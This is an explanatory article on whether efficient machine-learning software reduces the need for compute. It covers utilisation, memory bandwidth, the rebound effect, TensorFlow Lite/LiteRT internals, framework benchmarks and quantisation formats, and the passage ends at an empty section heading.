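# Does efficient machine-learning software, such as TensorFlow Lite, reduce the need for more compute?

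## What does it mean for software to save compute?

Machine-learning software is the code that trains AI models and runs them on computer chips. One example is TensorFlow Lite, which Google renamed LiteRT in 2024, a framework for running models on phones and other small devices. Software like this is designed to get the same answers from a model with less memory, time and energy.

People disagree about whether such savings mean that the world needs fewer chips. The debate intensified in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports that many commentators expected AI firms to spend less on chips, while others, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, expected cheaper AI to lead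 to more use. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "compute", which can mean either the arithmetic a model needs or the hardware that performs it.

### Models, operations and chips

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A fairly small language model has about 8 billion of them. During training, software runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Both consist almost entirely of multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results, and each multiplication or addition counts as one operation.

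The number of operations a language model needs is easy to estimate. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, or about 16 trillion for a request with 1,000 tokens in the question and answer combined. The average request is longer, at around 6,000 tokens in and 800 out, according to usage data cited by Epoch AI. Long texts also require some operations that this estimate leaves out.

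Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, because calculating how to adjust the weights requires further passes through it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule of six operations per weight per token of training text. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, about as many as three billion of the short requests take.

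AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of these operations at once. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do in a second if nothing held it up. For the H100, a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022, the peak is 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. (Engineers write FLOPs for a count of operations and FLOP/s for a rate, a small difference in spelling that causes a good deal of confusion.)

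Real programs run well below the chips' peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak they reach. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) computes it as the model's operations per second divided by the combined peak of all the chips in use. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found an average of about 20% for training on a collection of the company's clusters over two weeks. Reported figures can also be wrong. One of their training jobs reported 54% when counters on the chips showed 26%, because the training software had miscounted the model's operations.

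In inference the main obstacle is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The weights sit in memory, and the chip has to read them again for every token it generates. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for one chip and short texts:

time per step = the larger of (weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × weights × batch size ÷ peak speed)

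Batch size is the number of requests that the chip handles together. One version of the H100 reads 3.9 trillion bytes a second and performs at most 835 trillion operations a second. On this chip, reading the weights of the 8-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, takes about 4.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes about 0.02 milliseconds, so with one user the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With 214 users in the batch, each reading of the weights serves 214 tokens, and the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

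*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on that version of the chip. When the models processed a long prompt, with many tokens going through together, utilisation in the main matrix steps of the conventional models was 73–97%. When the models generated text for one to eight users, utilisation in the same steps was 6.5–12.7%. If anything, these low figures overstate the useful work done. The chip processes matrix rows in blocks of 64, so a batch of eight fills only an eighth of each block, but the chip's counters register the whole block as work.

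### Software, algorithmic and hardware efficiency

Software efficiency means getting more useful output from the same model on the same hardware through better code. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes running a speech model, built on an 8-billion-weight language model, on one H100. The original code handled requests one at a time and produced 52.7 tokens a second, at a utilisation of 0.096%. The team then adapted vLLM, an open-source inference framework for data-centre chips, to run the same model with up to 512 requests in progress at once, which raised output to 5,694.5 tokens a second and utilisation to 9.95%. Both figures rose about a hundredfold, as expected if the operations per token stayed the same and the chip spent less time idle. In 32-bit arithmetic, the new code produced exactly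 the same tokens as the old.

A hundredfold gain depends as much on how inefficient the old code was as on how good the new code is, and it appears only when hundreds of requests are waiting. Software that already works fairly well has less room for improvement. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) compared successive versions of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models. Version 2.1 was 43% more efficient than version 1.13 in one configuration, but with all the optional optimisations switched off, efficiency hardly changed between releases.

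Algorithmic efficiency improves when a change to the model, its data or its training method reduces the number of operations needed for a given level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared later image classifiers with AlexNet, the model that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, training a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations. The most efficient later model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

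Hardware efficiency means getting more operations per dollar, or per unit of energy, from better chips. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at release as the 2016 P100, but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, link hardware and algorithms in a chain: money buys operations, and operations produce performance. Software efficiency belongs in the middle of that chain because it determines what share of a chip's possible operations the chip actually performs. Gains at different links multiply, so it is hard to infer the cause of a fall in the price of an AI task from the fall alone. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a second image classifier, ResNet-50. The operations needed to match its accuracy fell tenfold,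 while entrants in a public competition cut the cost of doing so from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The two figures cover different periods, so one cannot simply divide them, but Hernandez and Brown count cheaper cloud computing and better utilisation among the notable causes of the fall in cost.

Some techniques fall into more than one of these categories. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, changes the model slightly, requires code that can handle the shorter format and helps most on chips designed for it.

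### From operations to chips

Two pieces of accounting connect all this to the amount of hardware:

total operations = number of tasks × operations per task

chips needed = operations per second ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

More efficient algorithms reduce the number of operations per task, better chips raise peak speed, and better code mostly raises utilisation. The number of tasks still depends on what people want to do with AI and what it costs them.

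Epoch AI uses the second formula in reverse to estimate how much compute went into models whose developers did not publish the figure. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

A service that receives a million of the short requests a day, at 16 trillion operations each, needs 1.6 × 10^19 operations a day, or about 1.85 × 10^14 a second. Suppose its chips have a peak of 10^15 operations a second, close to that of an H100, and that better software raises utilisation from 10% to 40%. The last two rows of the table show what happens if requests then grow tenfold.

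| Requests a day | Operations a second | Utilisation | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.85 × 10^14 | 10% | 2 |
| 1 million | 1.85 × 10^14 | 40% | 1 |
| 10 million | 1.85 × 10^15 | 10% | 19 |
| 10 million | 1.85 × 10^15 | 40% | 5 |

The example spreads requests evenly over the day, but real services receive them in bursts. *Valve* (2026), which describes a system for sharing chips between urgent and non-urgent work, notes that operators keep spare chips for the peaks, which leaves those chips underused on average. If the busiest moment brings three times the average load, the million-request service needs six chips with the old software and two with the new.

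### Three claims that sound alike

"Better software reduces the need for compute" can mean that one task needs less hardware time. In the example, a request occupies a chip for 0.16 seconds with the old software and 0.04 seconds with the new, although it takes 16 trillion operations either way. Most published efficiency results are of this kind, and anyone with a chip can check them by timing the task.

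Saving compute can also mean that a fixed workload needs less hardware. At a million requests a day, the saving per request cuts the service from two chips to one. The software became four times as efficient, but the chip count only halved because chips come in whole numbers. A service that already needed just one chip would still need it, and the chip would be idle more of the time.

In the strongest sense, software saves compute if it reduces the total amount of hardware needed. That does not happen in the example, where the service goes from two chips to five after requests grow tenfold, even though each request takes a quarter of the chip time it used to. Total hardware would fall only if requests grew less than fourfold, because fourfold growth cancels out the fourfold gain in efficiency.

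Whether the better software caused the extra purchases depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose requests would have reached ten million a day anyway, because the service had become fashionable. The old software would then have needed 19 chips, so the new software saved 14. Suppose instead that requests would have stayed at a million a day, and grew only because answers had become cheap enough to put in every search box. Then the operator would have stopped at two chips, and the improvement led it to buy three more. The operator ends up with five chips in both cases, so a rising chip count alone can't show whether the software saved hardware. Ignoring the rounding to whole chips, it saved hardware overall if demand without it would have exceeded 2.5 million requests a day.

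In economic terms, software efficiency is a substitute for hardware if more of it leads people to buy less hardware than they otherwise would, and a complement if it leads them to buy more. Which one it is depends on how strongly use responds to a lower price (the price elasticity of demand), and therefore on how much of the saving is offset by extra use (the rebound effect). Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress and spending uses "substitute" differently. It calls AI a "gross substitute" in relation to other goods, such as human labour, and in that sense being a substitute leads to more spending on compute.

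Whether efficient software reduces the need for compute matters to forecasters of AI progress because many of them track effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If greater efficiency leads developers to buy fewer chips, the drop in training compute offsets part of the efficiency gain, and effective compute rises slowly. If it leads them to buy more, the two gains compound, and demand for chips and electricity rises too.

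## How does TensorFlow Lite run a model with less hardware?

Google released TensorFlow Lite in 2017 as the successor to TensorFlow Mobile, an earlier phone version of its TensorFlow framework. TensorFlow Mobile took up about 1.5 MB. Google's *Announcing TensorFlow Lite* reports that the new interpreter, the program that runs the model, takes up 70 KB, or 300 KB with all its operators. An operator is one step of a model, such as a matrix multiplication. By September 2024, when Google renamed the software LiteRT, it was running in more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices, according to Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024).

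A smaller interpreter saves storage, but most of the savings come from preparing the model before it reaches the phone. The weights no longer change after training, so software can work out in advance which steps the phone can skip or merge and how much memory each step needs. This preparation mainly reduces memory use and the time the chip spends moving data, and very little of it reduces the number of multiplications.

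Google uses MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, as the example in its current LiteRT documentation. The model takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and returns a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object. It has about 3.5 million weights, or 14 MB at four bytes each, and needs roughly 600 million operations per image, less than a twentieth of what an 8-billion-weight language model needs for one token.

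### Converting the model

A developer trains the classifier in a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, where the model consists of Python code and a set of weights. A converter turns the code into a fixed list of operators and saves the list and the weights in a .tflite file. *Native Model Authoring for Edge with LiteRT Tensor API* (Yu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this route for most projects, although Google now also lets developers write a model for LiteRT directly in C++.

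The converter saves storage and memory by leaving out whatever is needed only for training. Adam, a common method for adjusting the weights, stores two extra numbers per weight, which increases MobileNetV2 from 14 MB to 42 MB. The phone doesn't need these numbers or the code that calculates them. It also doesn't need dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

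Other steps affect the answer but don't have to run separately. MobileNetV2 has 52 convolutions, operators that slide small grids of weights across the image, and a step known as batch normalisation follows each of them. Batch normalisation rescales the results to keep training stable:

convolution: y = Wx

normalisation: z = γ(y − μ) ÷ σ + β

both together: z = (γ ÷ σ)Wx + (β − γμ ÷ σ)

Here x is the input, W the weights, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the results, and γ and β two numbers that the model learns. During training, μ and σ change with each batch of images. In the finished model, μ, σ, γ and β are all constants, so the converter can multiply them into the weights once and remove the 52 normalisation steps.

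After 35 of the convolutions, the model applies an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and numbers above six with six. Changing the weights can't reproduce this, but the convolution kernel can apply the function to each number just before writing it to memory, a technique called operator fusion. *Scaling On-Device GPU Inference for Large Generative Models* (Lee, Kulik and Grundmann, 2025) describes operator fusion as merging several memory-bound operations into one kernel, which saves memory transfers and the overhead of starting each kernel.

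Fusing a convolution with the normalisation and activation that follow it reduces memory traffic. The largest intermediate result in MobileNetV2 contains 1.2 million numbers, or 4.8 MB. If the three steps ran separately, the convolution would write 4.8 MB, and the normalisation and activation would each read and write the same amount, for a total of 24 MB. The fused kernel writes 4.8 MB once. In practice, a chip's cache absorbs some of this traffic. If the converter fuses every normalisation and activation into its convolution and drops the dropout step, the model shrinks from 152 steps to 64. Removing the normalisation saves only about 2% of the arithmetic, however, because the convolutions account for nearly all of it.

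Fusion still yields small gains in newer models. *LiteRT August Release*, the notes for a 2026 version, reports that Google made text generation about 5% faster on GPUs by treating the steps that encode each token's position as a single operator. Developers can also have the converter store the weights in fewer bits (quantisation), which shrinks the file further.

### Loading and running the file

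A program has to parse a model stored in TensorFlow's own format, protocol buffers. It reads the file and builds a second copy of the contents in memory, in a form it can use. Vulkan's *TensorFlow Lite*, a page in the graphics standard's documentation, gives the example of a 50 MB model that might need 100 MB while it loads.

The .tflite file uses a Google format called FlatBuffers, which arranges data on disk the same way the program uses it in memory. The operating system maps the file into the app's memory, and the interpreter finds each weight by its position without unpacking anything. For MobileNetV2, this avoids a second 14 MB copy and helps the app start faster. The format saves time mostly when the app loads the model, and much less when it classifies each image, though TensorFlow also lists faster inference among the format's advantages.

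Besides the weights, the phone has to hold the intermediate results that each operator produces for later ones to read. At four bytes per number, MobileNetV2's intermediate results add up to about 27 MB, nearly twice the size of the weights. Training software has to keep most of them to calculate adjustments to the weights later. During inference, a result is no longer needed once the last operator that reads it has finished.

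LiteRT therefore plans its memory before running the model. For each result, the planner records which operator writes it and which one reads it last. Two results can share the same memory if they aren't needed at the same time. Finding the best arrangement would take too long for a large model, so planners follow simple rules, such as placing the largest results first and fitting smaller ones into the gaps. With sharing, MobileNetV2's intermediate results take up only about 7 MB, according to TensorFlow (2020). Sharing can't reduce this much further, because the phone has to hold the largest operator's input and output at the same time, and those take up 6 MB.

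Larger models benefit more. Lee and colleagues, who work at Google, applied one of these planning rules to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, and reduced the memory for its intermediate results from 4.31 GB to 387 MB. One of the phones used in their tests has 8 GB of memory, which all its apps share. Memory planning doesn't change the arithmetic, but it can determine whether a model fits on a device. Kelly (2023), a software engineer who worked on the planner, also says that sharing memory among intermediate results lets models run on smaller devices.

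With the memory laid out, the interpreter goes through the list of operators and calls the kernel for each. It has few decisions left to make, which matters more for small models than for large ones. Nachin, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuTorch*, measured this kind of overhead in two frameworks from the PyTorch project, using a model with just one multiplication and one addition. PyTorch Mobile, the older framework, took 654,009 processor cycles to load and run the model, and its successor ExecuTorch took 9,272. On a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second, the difference is about 0.2 milliseconds, and roughly half of that is loading, which an app does only once. This is negligible for a language model that takes seconds to answer, but considerable for a model like MobileNetV3, the successor to MobileNetV2, which takes only about half a millisecond per image on a fast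 phone.

### Passing work to faster kernels and other chips

A delegate is software that takes over a group of operators from the interpreter and runs them itself, often on another processor. On the CPU, a phone's general-purpose processor, LiteRT uses XNNPACK, Google's library of optimised kernels. These kernels use instructions that process several numbers at once, spread the work over the CPU's cores and come in versions tuned to different processors. The same chip therefore finishes the same arithmetic sooner and usually uses less energy.

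Phones also have a graphics processor, or GPU, which does many operations in parallel. LiteRT runs models on it through ML Drift, an engine that Google introduced in 2025. ML Drift examines the phone's GPU when the app starts, then chooses kernels and a memory layout that suit it. Lee and colleagues found that arranging the weights well sped up matrix multiplication by up to 20%.

Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) report in *LiteRT*, a Google announcement, that LiteRT is on average 1.4 times faster on GPUs than TensorFlow Lite was with its old GPU delegate. Both versions use the GPU, so the gain comes from software. A model that took 10 milliseconds of GPU time per image would now take about 7.

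Google's most impressive figures compare different chips. Shieh, Heo and Li (2025) wrote in *LiteRT* that GPUs and neural processing units (NPUs), which are built specifically for neural networks, can run models up to 25 times faster than a CPU and use up to 5 times less power. The figures come from Google's internal tests, and the announcement later attributes them to NPUs alone. "Less power" could also mean either energy per answer or power draw while running. The first would be a fivefold saving, but an NPU that draws a fifth of the power and finishes 25 times sooner would use 125 times less energy per answer. By January 2026, Google was reporting speeds up to 100 times those of a CPU.

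These gains come from both software and hardware. The NPU is an extra processor that someone had to design and manufacture, and the phone's buyer paid for it. If the phone already has one, using it is a saving over leaving it idle, but the gains don't mean that LiteRT lets a developer do the same job with a twenty-fifth of the hardware.

The speedup from using an NPU also varies a lot between models. Nachin and colleagues timed image classifiers on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, a 2025 phone, using ExecuTorch and 8-bit numbers throughout. Moving from the CPU to the NPU made MobileNetV3 about 2 times faster, ResNet-50 9 times faster and a larger model, ViT, 17 times faster. MobileNetV3 is small and took only 0.51 milliseconds on the CPU, so there was less time to save.

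An NPU helps only when its delegate supports the model's operators. When Nachin and colleagues ran ViT through LiteRT's NPU delegate, the delegate supported only some of the operators, so most of the work stayed on the CPU. The model took 91 milliseconds, compared with 116 on the CPU alone. ExecuTorch ran it on the same NPU in 3.8 milliseconds. In this case, better software made the model about 24 times faster on the same chip, which is about the same as Google's headline figure for changing chips.

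Splitting a model between processors adds running time. ExecuTorch's GPU delegate lacked four types of operator that ViT uses, so it broke the model into 25 pieces, with CPU steps in between. Those steps took about 29% of the running time, and copying data back and forth took another 5–6%. A GPU isn't always faster, even when it supports every operator in the model. LiteRT ran MobileNetV3 in 0.83 milliseconds on the GPU and 0.70 on the CPU, although the CPU version had the advantage of a shorter number format.

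Developers may also use the extra speed to run a larger model instead of saving hardware. Google's video-calling app, Meet, has to separate people from their backgrounds in every frame. Parikh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* that moving this task to the NPU allowed Meet to use a model 25 times larger at the same speed. The larger model presumably produced cleaner edges around people's hair, but it did not reduce the phone's workload.

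### LiteRT since the renaming

When Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in 2024, it changed only the name. Since then it has replaced much of the software, but kept the .tflite format so that old models still run. The main change for developers is the CompiledModel API, the set of commands that apps now use to access LiteRT. The app specifies a CPU, GPU or NPU, and LiteRT compiles the model for it, sets up the delegate and sends unsupported operators to another processor. With the older Interpreter API, developers had to set up delegates themselves.

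The new interface also saves some work outside the model. A camera image already in GPU memory can stay there, whereas previously the CPU might have had to copy it. The CPU can now prepare one frame while the GPU analyses another. In Google's demonstration app, which separates people from backgrounds, these changes made the whole process up to twice as fast.

Developers can compile a model for a particular chip in advance or let the phone compile it. Compiling in advance makes the app start faster and use less memory at launch, but each type of chip then needs its own file. If the phone compiles the model, one file works everywhere, but the first start is slower.

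LiteRT now converts models from PyTorch and JAX as well as TensorFlow. On Android it supports NPUs from several manufacturers, including Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung, and the August 2026 release added support for Intel's NPUs in laptops. Support for Apple's is still to come. Google's *Tensor SDK Beta release notes* (2026) list 2.3.0, released in October 2026, as the latest stable version, followed by test builds of 2.4.0 in November. The old TensorFlow Lite packages now receive only critical security and stability updates, according to Google's project page, *LiteRT*.

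### How LiteRT compares with other frameworks

LiteRT has several competitors. Meta's ExecuTorch works directly with PyTorch. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs models in ONNX, a format that many training tools can produce. The open-source llama.cpp specialises in language models and uses kernels that its developers wrote by hand for particular designs.

Nachin and colleagues ran all four on the Galaxy S25 Ultra's CPU with Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights. They stored most of the weights in four bits each and used the framework versions available at the end of March 2026. The prompt and the answer were each 256 tokens long. The table gives the slowest and fastest of three runs.

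| Framework | File format | Target hardware | Reading the prompt (tokens a second) | Writing the answer (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRT | .tflite, or .litertlm for language models | CPUs, GPUs and NPUs in phones, computers and small devices | 143–150 | 31.4–33.0 |
| ExecuTorch | .pte | CPUs, GPUs and NPUs, from microcontrollers to computers | 525–529 | 65.9–67.1 |
| ONNX Runtime | .onnx, plus a file of weights | CPUs, GPUs and NPUs in phones and computers | 284–329 | 60.4–64.7 |
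| llama.cpp | .gguf | CPUs and GPUs; some NPUs experimentally | 513–538 | 65.6–66.5 |

LiteRT does badly here, but the ExecuTorch team was testing its own framework, which it built while most of its members worked at Meta. Wang, Parikh and colleagues at Google report the opposite result on the same model of phone. In their tests, LiteRT processed prompts and generated text faster than llama.cpp on both the CPU and the GPU when running Gemma 3 1B, a Google language model of similar size.

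Both results could be correct. Google distributes versions of Gemma that it has already converted and optimised for LiteRT, while Meta's team exported other companies' models as well as its own. In Meta's tests, LiteRT generated only about 12 tokens a second with Qwen3 0.6B, which should run faster than Llama 3.2 1B because it is little more than half the size. The slow speed looks more like the result of a poor conversion than a limit of the engine. LiteRT also failed to export one of the four image classifiers and crashed with many models on the GPU. These problems matter to developers whose models Google has not prepared, even if a well-converted model would run much faster.

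An independent comparison would help, but two other benchmarks from 2026 leave out LiteRT. *MobiBench* (Hariharan, Suresh and Yashwanth, 2026) covers only llama.cpp. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) covers five frameworks on four phones, in more than 400 configurations and with energy measurements, but llama.cpp is the only one of the five that appears in the table.

ExecuTorch, ONNX Runtime and llama.cpp differ widely in how fast they read the prompt, but they write the answer at nearly the same speed. Memory bandwidth is probably the limit, because a phone, like the H100, has to read the weights again for every token it writes. The llama.cpp file is about 760 MB, so writing 66 tokens a second requires reading roughly 50 GB a second, however good the kernels are.

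Faster chips run into the same problem. On the phone's NPU, ExecuTorch read the prompt more than five times as fast as on the CPU, but it wrote only about 47 tokens a second, fewer than before. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared ML Drift with MLC LLM, an open-source framework, on another phone's GPU. With Llama 3.2 3B, ML Drift read 791 tokens a second to MLC LLM's 89, but wrote 12.5 to its 11.2. (ML Drift was using 8-bit weights and MLC LLM 4-bit ones, so ML Drift had more data to read per token.)

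If bandwidth is the limit, a smaller file should speed up the model even when better kernels no longer do. Nachin and colleagues also tried a more compact version of Llama 3.2 1B, in which larger groups of weights share scaling factors. ExecuTorch's file shrank by about 10%, from 821 to 742 MiB, and ExecuTorch generated text about 8% faster on the same CPU.

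## How much is saved by storing a model in fewer bits?

Training software usually produces weights of 16 or 32 bits each. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, while quantising a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a language model's file about 3.5 times smaller and lets the model write text up to 3.5 times faster on a phone or laptop. Most models lose little accuracy at 4 bits, but many lose a lot at 3 or fewer.

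### Rounding weights by hand

The usual method comes from Google, and TensorFlow Lite adopted it early on. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, define it with one equation:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the gap between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero point is the integer that stands for 0. The format has to represent 0 exactly because many operators pad the edges of their input with zeros.

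Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.60 and each is stored in four bits as an integer from 0 to 15. These 16 integers have 15 gaps between them, so the scale is 0.90 ÷ 15 = 0.06, and the zero point is 0.30 ÷ 0.06 = 5. To quantise a weight, the software divides it by the scale, rounds the result and adds 5.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Recovered value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
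| −0.30 | −5.00 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −1.33 | 4 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 4.17 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 10.00 | 15 | 0.60 | 0 |

*Training Integer-Only Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the rounding error is never more than half the scale, so here it is at most 0.03. With 8 bits, the same range has 255 gaps, and the largest possible error falls to about 0.002. Each bit removed saves the same amount of memory but roughly doubles the rounding error, so the last few bits removed add the most error.

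One unusually large weight can increase the rounding error for the other weights that share its scale. If the largest weight were 6.0 instead of 0.60, the scale would rise to 0.42, and the software would round −0.08 to 0 and 0.25 to 0.42. To limit this error, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes Q4_0, one of the older 4-bit formats in llama.cpp. Q4_0 stores weights in blocks of 32, as integers from −8 to 7 with a zero point of 0. With one 16-bit scale per block, each weight takes up an average of (32 × 4 + 16) ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits. Smaller blocks would reduce the rounding error but require more scales.

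### Memory and speed of an 8-billion-weight model

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, and 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits. A phone with 8 GB of memory can't hold the 16-bit version, but it can hold the 4.5-bit version with 3.5 GB left for everything else.

Since the phone reads all the weights again for each token, a smaller file also raises its top speed. At 60 GB a second, the limits are:

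16 bits: 60 ÷ 16 = 3.75 tokens a second

4.5 bits: 60 ÷ 4.5 = 13.3 tokens a second

Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip also reads the KV cache, its stored results for the earlier tokens of the conversation.

The number of operations stays the same. llama.cpp stores the weights in fewer bits but expands them before using them in the calculation, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide from the developers of the Qwen models. Quantisation therefore adds a little work, but the model still runs faster because the arithmetic units spend less time waiting for weights. To write 13.3 tokens a second from 16-bit weights, the phone would need memory that could supply 213 GB a second, so for this job the software replaces better hardware.

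### GGUF and its formats

The llama.cpp project introduced its file format, GGUF, in August 2023, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. Under the specification from ggml, the library llama.cpp runs on, a single file holds everything a program needs to load the model. The operating system can map this file straight into memory, as it can a .tflite file. The file records the number format of each array of weights separately, so one model can mix several formats.

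In a format name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits and the M stands for medium, between S (small) and L (large). The K marks a newer family of formats that group 256 weights into a super-block and also store the scales of the smaller blocks inside it in fewer bits. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that these formats also give more bits to the parts of a model that suffer most from rounding, such as the attention layers.

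The table shows common formats for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The sizes and speeds come from *quantize*, the guide to llama.cpp's quantisation tool. The guide doesn't list the machine used to measure the speeds. The scores come from Kurt, who tested the version Meta trained to follow instructions. The average covers five tests, and the maths score comes from one of them, GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

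| Format | Bits per weight | File (GB) | Reading a prompt (tokens a second) | Writing (tokens a second) | Average score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 923 | 29 | 69.5 | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 865 | 51 | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 6.6 | 812 | 59 | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 5.7 | 759 | 67 | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 4.9 | 822 | 72 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
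| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 4.0 | 783 | 72 | 68.1 | 73.2 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 3.7 | 752 | 70 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The Q4_K_M file is 3.3 times smaller than the original, and the model generates text 2.5 times faster. It processes prompts 11% more slowly, because arithmetic limits the speed of that step and expanding the weights adds more of it. Going below 4 bits brings no further speed gain. Q3_K_S is a quarter smaller than Q4_K_M but slightly slower, probably because its weights take more work to unpack.

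The format names understate the size of the files. Debian's manual page for the same tool lists IQ1_S as a 1.56-bit format, but a Llama 3.1 8B file of that type averages 2.0 bits per weight.

### Quantising activations as well as weights

Software can also quantise the activations, the intermediate results that pass from one operator to the next. The chip can then multiply short integers directly instead of expanding the weights first. Jacob and colleagues derive the rule by putting their equation into an ordinary matrix multiplication:

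output integer = output zero point + M × sum of (weight integer − its zero point) × (input integer − its zero point)

M = weight scale × input scale ÷ output scale

The three scales don't change while the model runs, so the software can work out M in advance. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products in 32 bits so the sum doesn't overflow, and applies M once at the end.

Activations are harder to round than weights because they depend on the input. Jacob and colleagues estimated activation ranges during training, while newer software often calculates a new scale for each token. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models also produce a few activations up to 100 times larger than the average. In its tests, models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations often did as well as models with 8-bit integers for both. *Benchmarking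 Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found that the weights caused more trouble in another family of formats. Once the weights were at 4 bits, cutting the activations from 16 bits to 8 did little further harm.

### Rounding after training or during it

Most people quantise a model after training. The simplest method just rounds every weight to the nearest value the smaller format can store. GPTQ, a popular alternative, runs some sample text through the model and adjusts the weights to compensate for the rounding errors.

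The choice of sample text greatly affects accuracy at low precision. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) used GPTQ to reduce Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to 3 bits. Its average accuracy was 28% with Wikipedia text as the sample and 65% with the model's own worked solutions to maths problems, compared with 73% for the original model.

The other option is to account for quantisation during training. In the version that Jacob and colleagues describe, the software rounds the weights each time it runs the model on a training example, but adjusts a full-precision copy. It needs the copy because most adjustments are too small to move a 4-bit or 8-bit weight to its next value. The weights gradually settle at values that still work after rounding. Jacob and colleagues found that rounding after training worked well enough for large image models but made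 small ones much less accurate.

Lian and colleagues got Qwen3-4B up to 68% at 3 bits with a recent method of this kind. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) recommends training the quantised model to imitate the original's outputs. Both approaches require the developer to use compute on training to save it later, which makes more sense for a model that millions of people will use.

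### Pruning and distillation

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights. Setting scattered weights to zero saves little by itself, because the file has to store either the zeros or their positions, and most kernels take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Removing whole layers works on any chip, and llama.cpp's quantisation tool has an option for it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of about 218 million weights each, so removing three would shrink the model by about 8% and save a similar share of the operations. Quantisation to 4 bits saves much more memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Pruned models usually need further training to recover some of the lost accuracy.

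Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion weights, to write training examples for Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Kurtić and colleagues tested six of these models on maths and science questions. The 32-billion-weight model averaged 76.3%, level with the 70-billion one, while the smallest scored 50.0%. Developers can also quantise a distilled model. The 14-billion-weight model scored 72.8% with 4-bit weights, compared with 65.8% for the 7-billion one with 16-bit weights. At these precisions, the larger model takes up less memory but needs about twice as many operations per token.

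### How much accuracy the smaller formats lose

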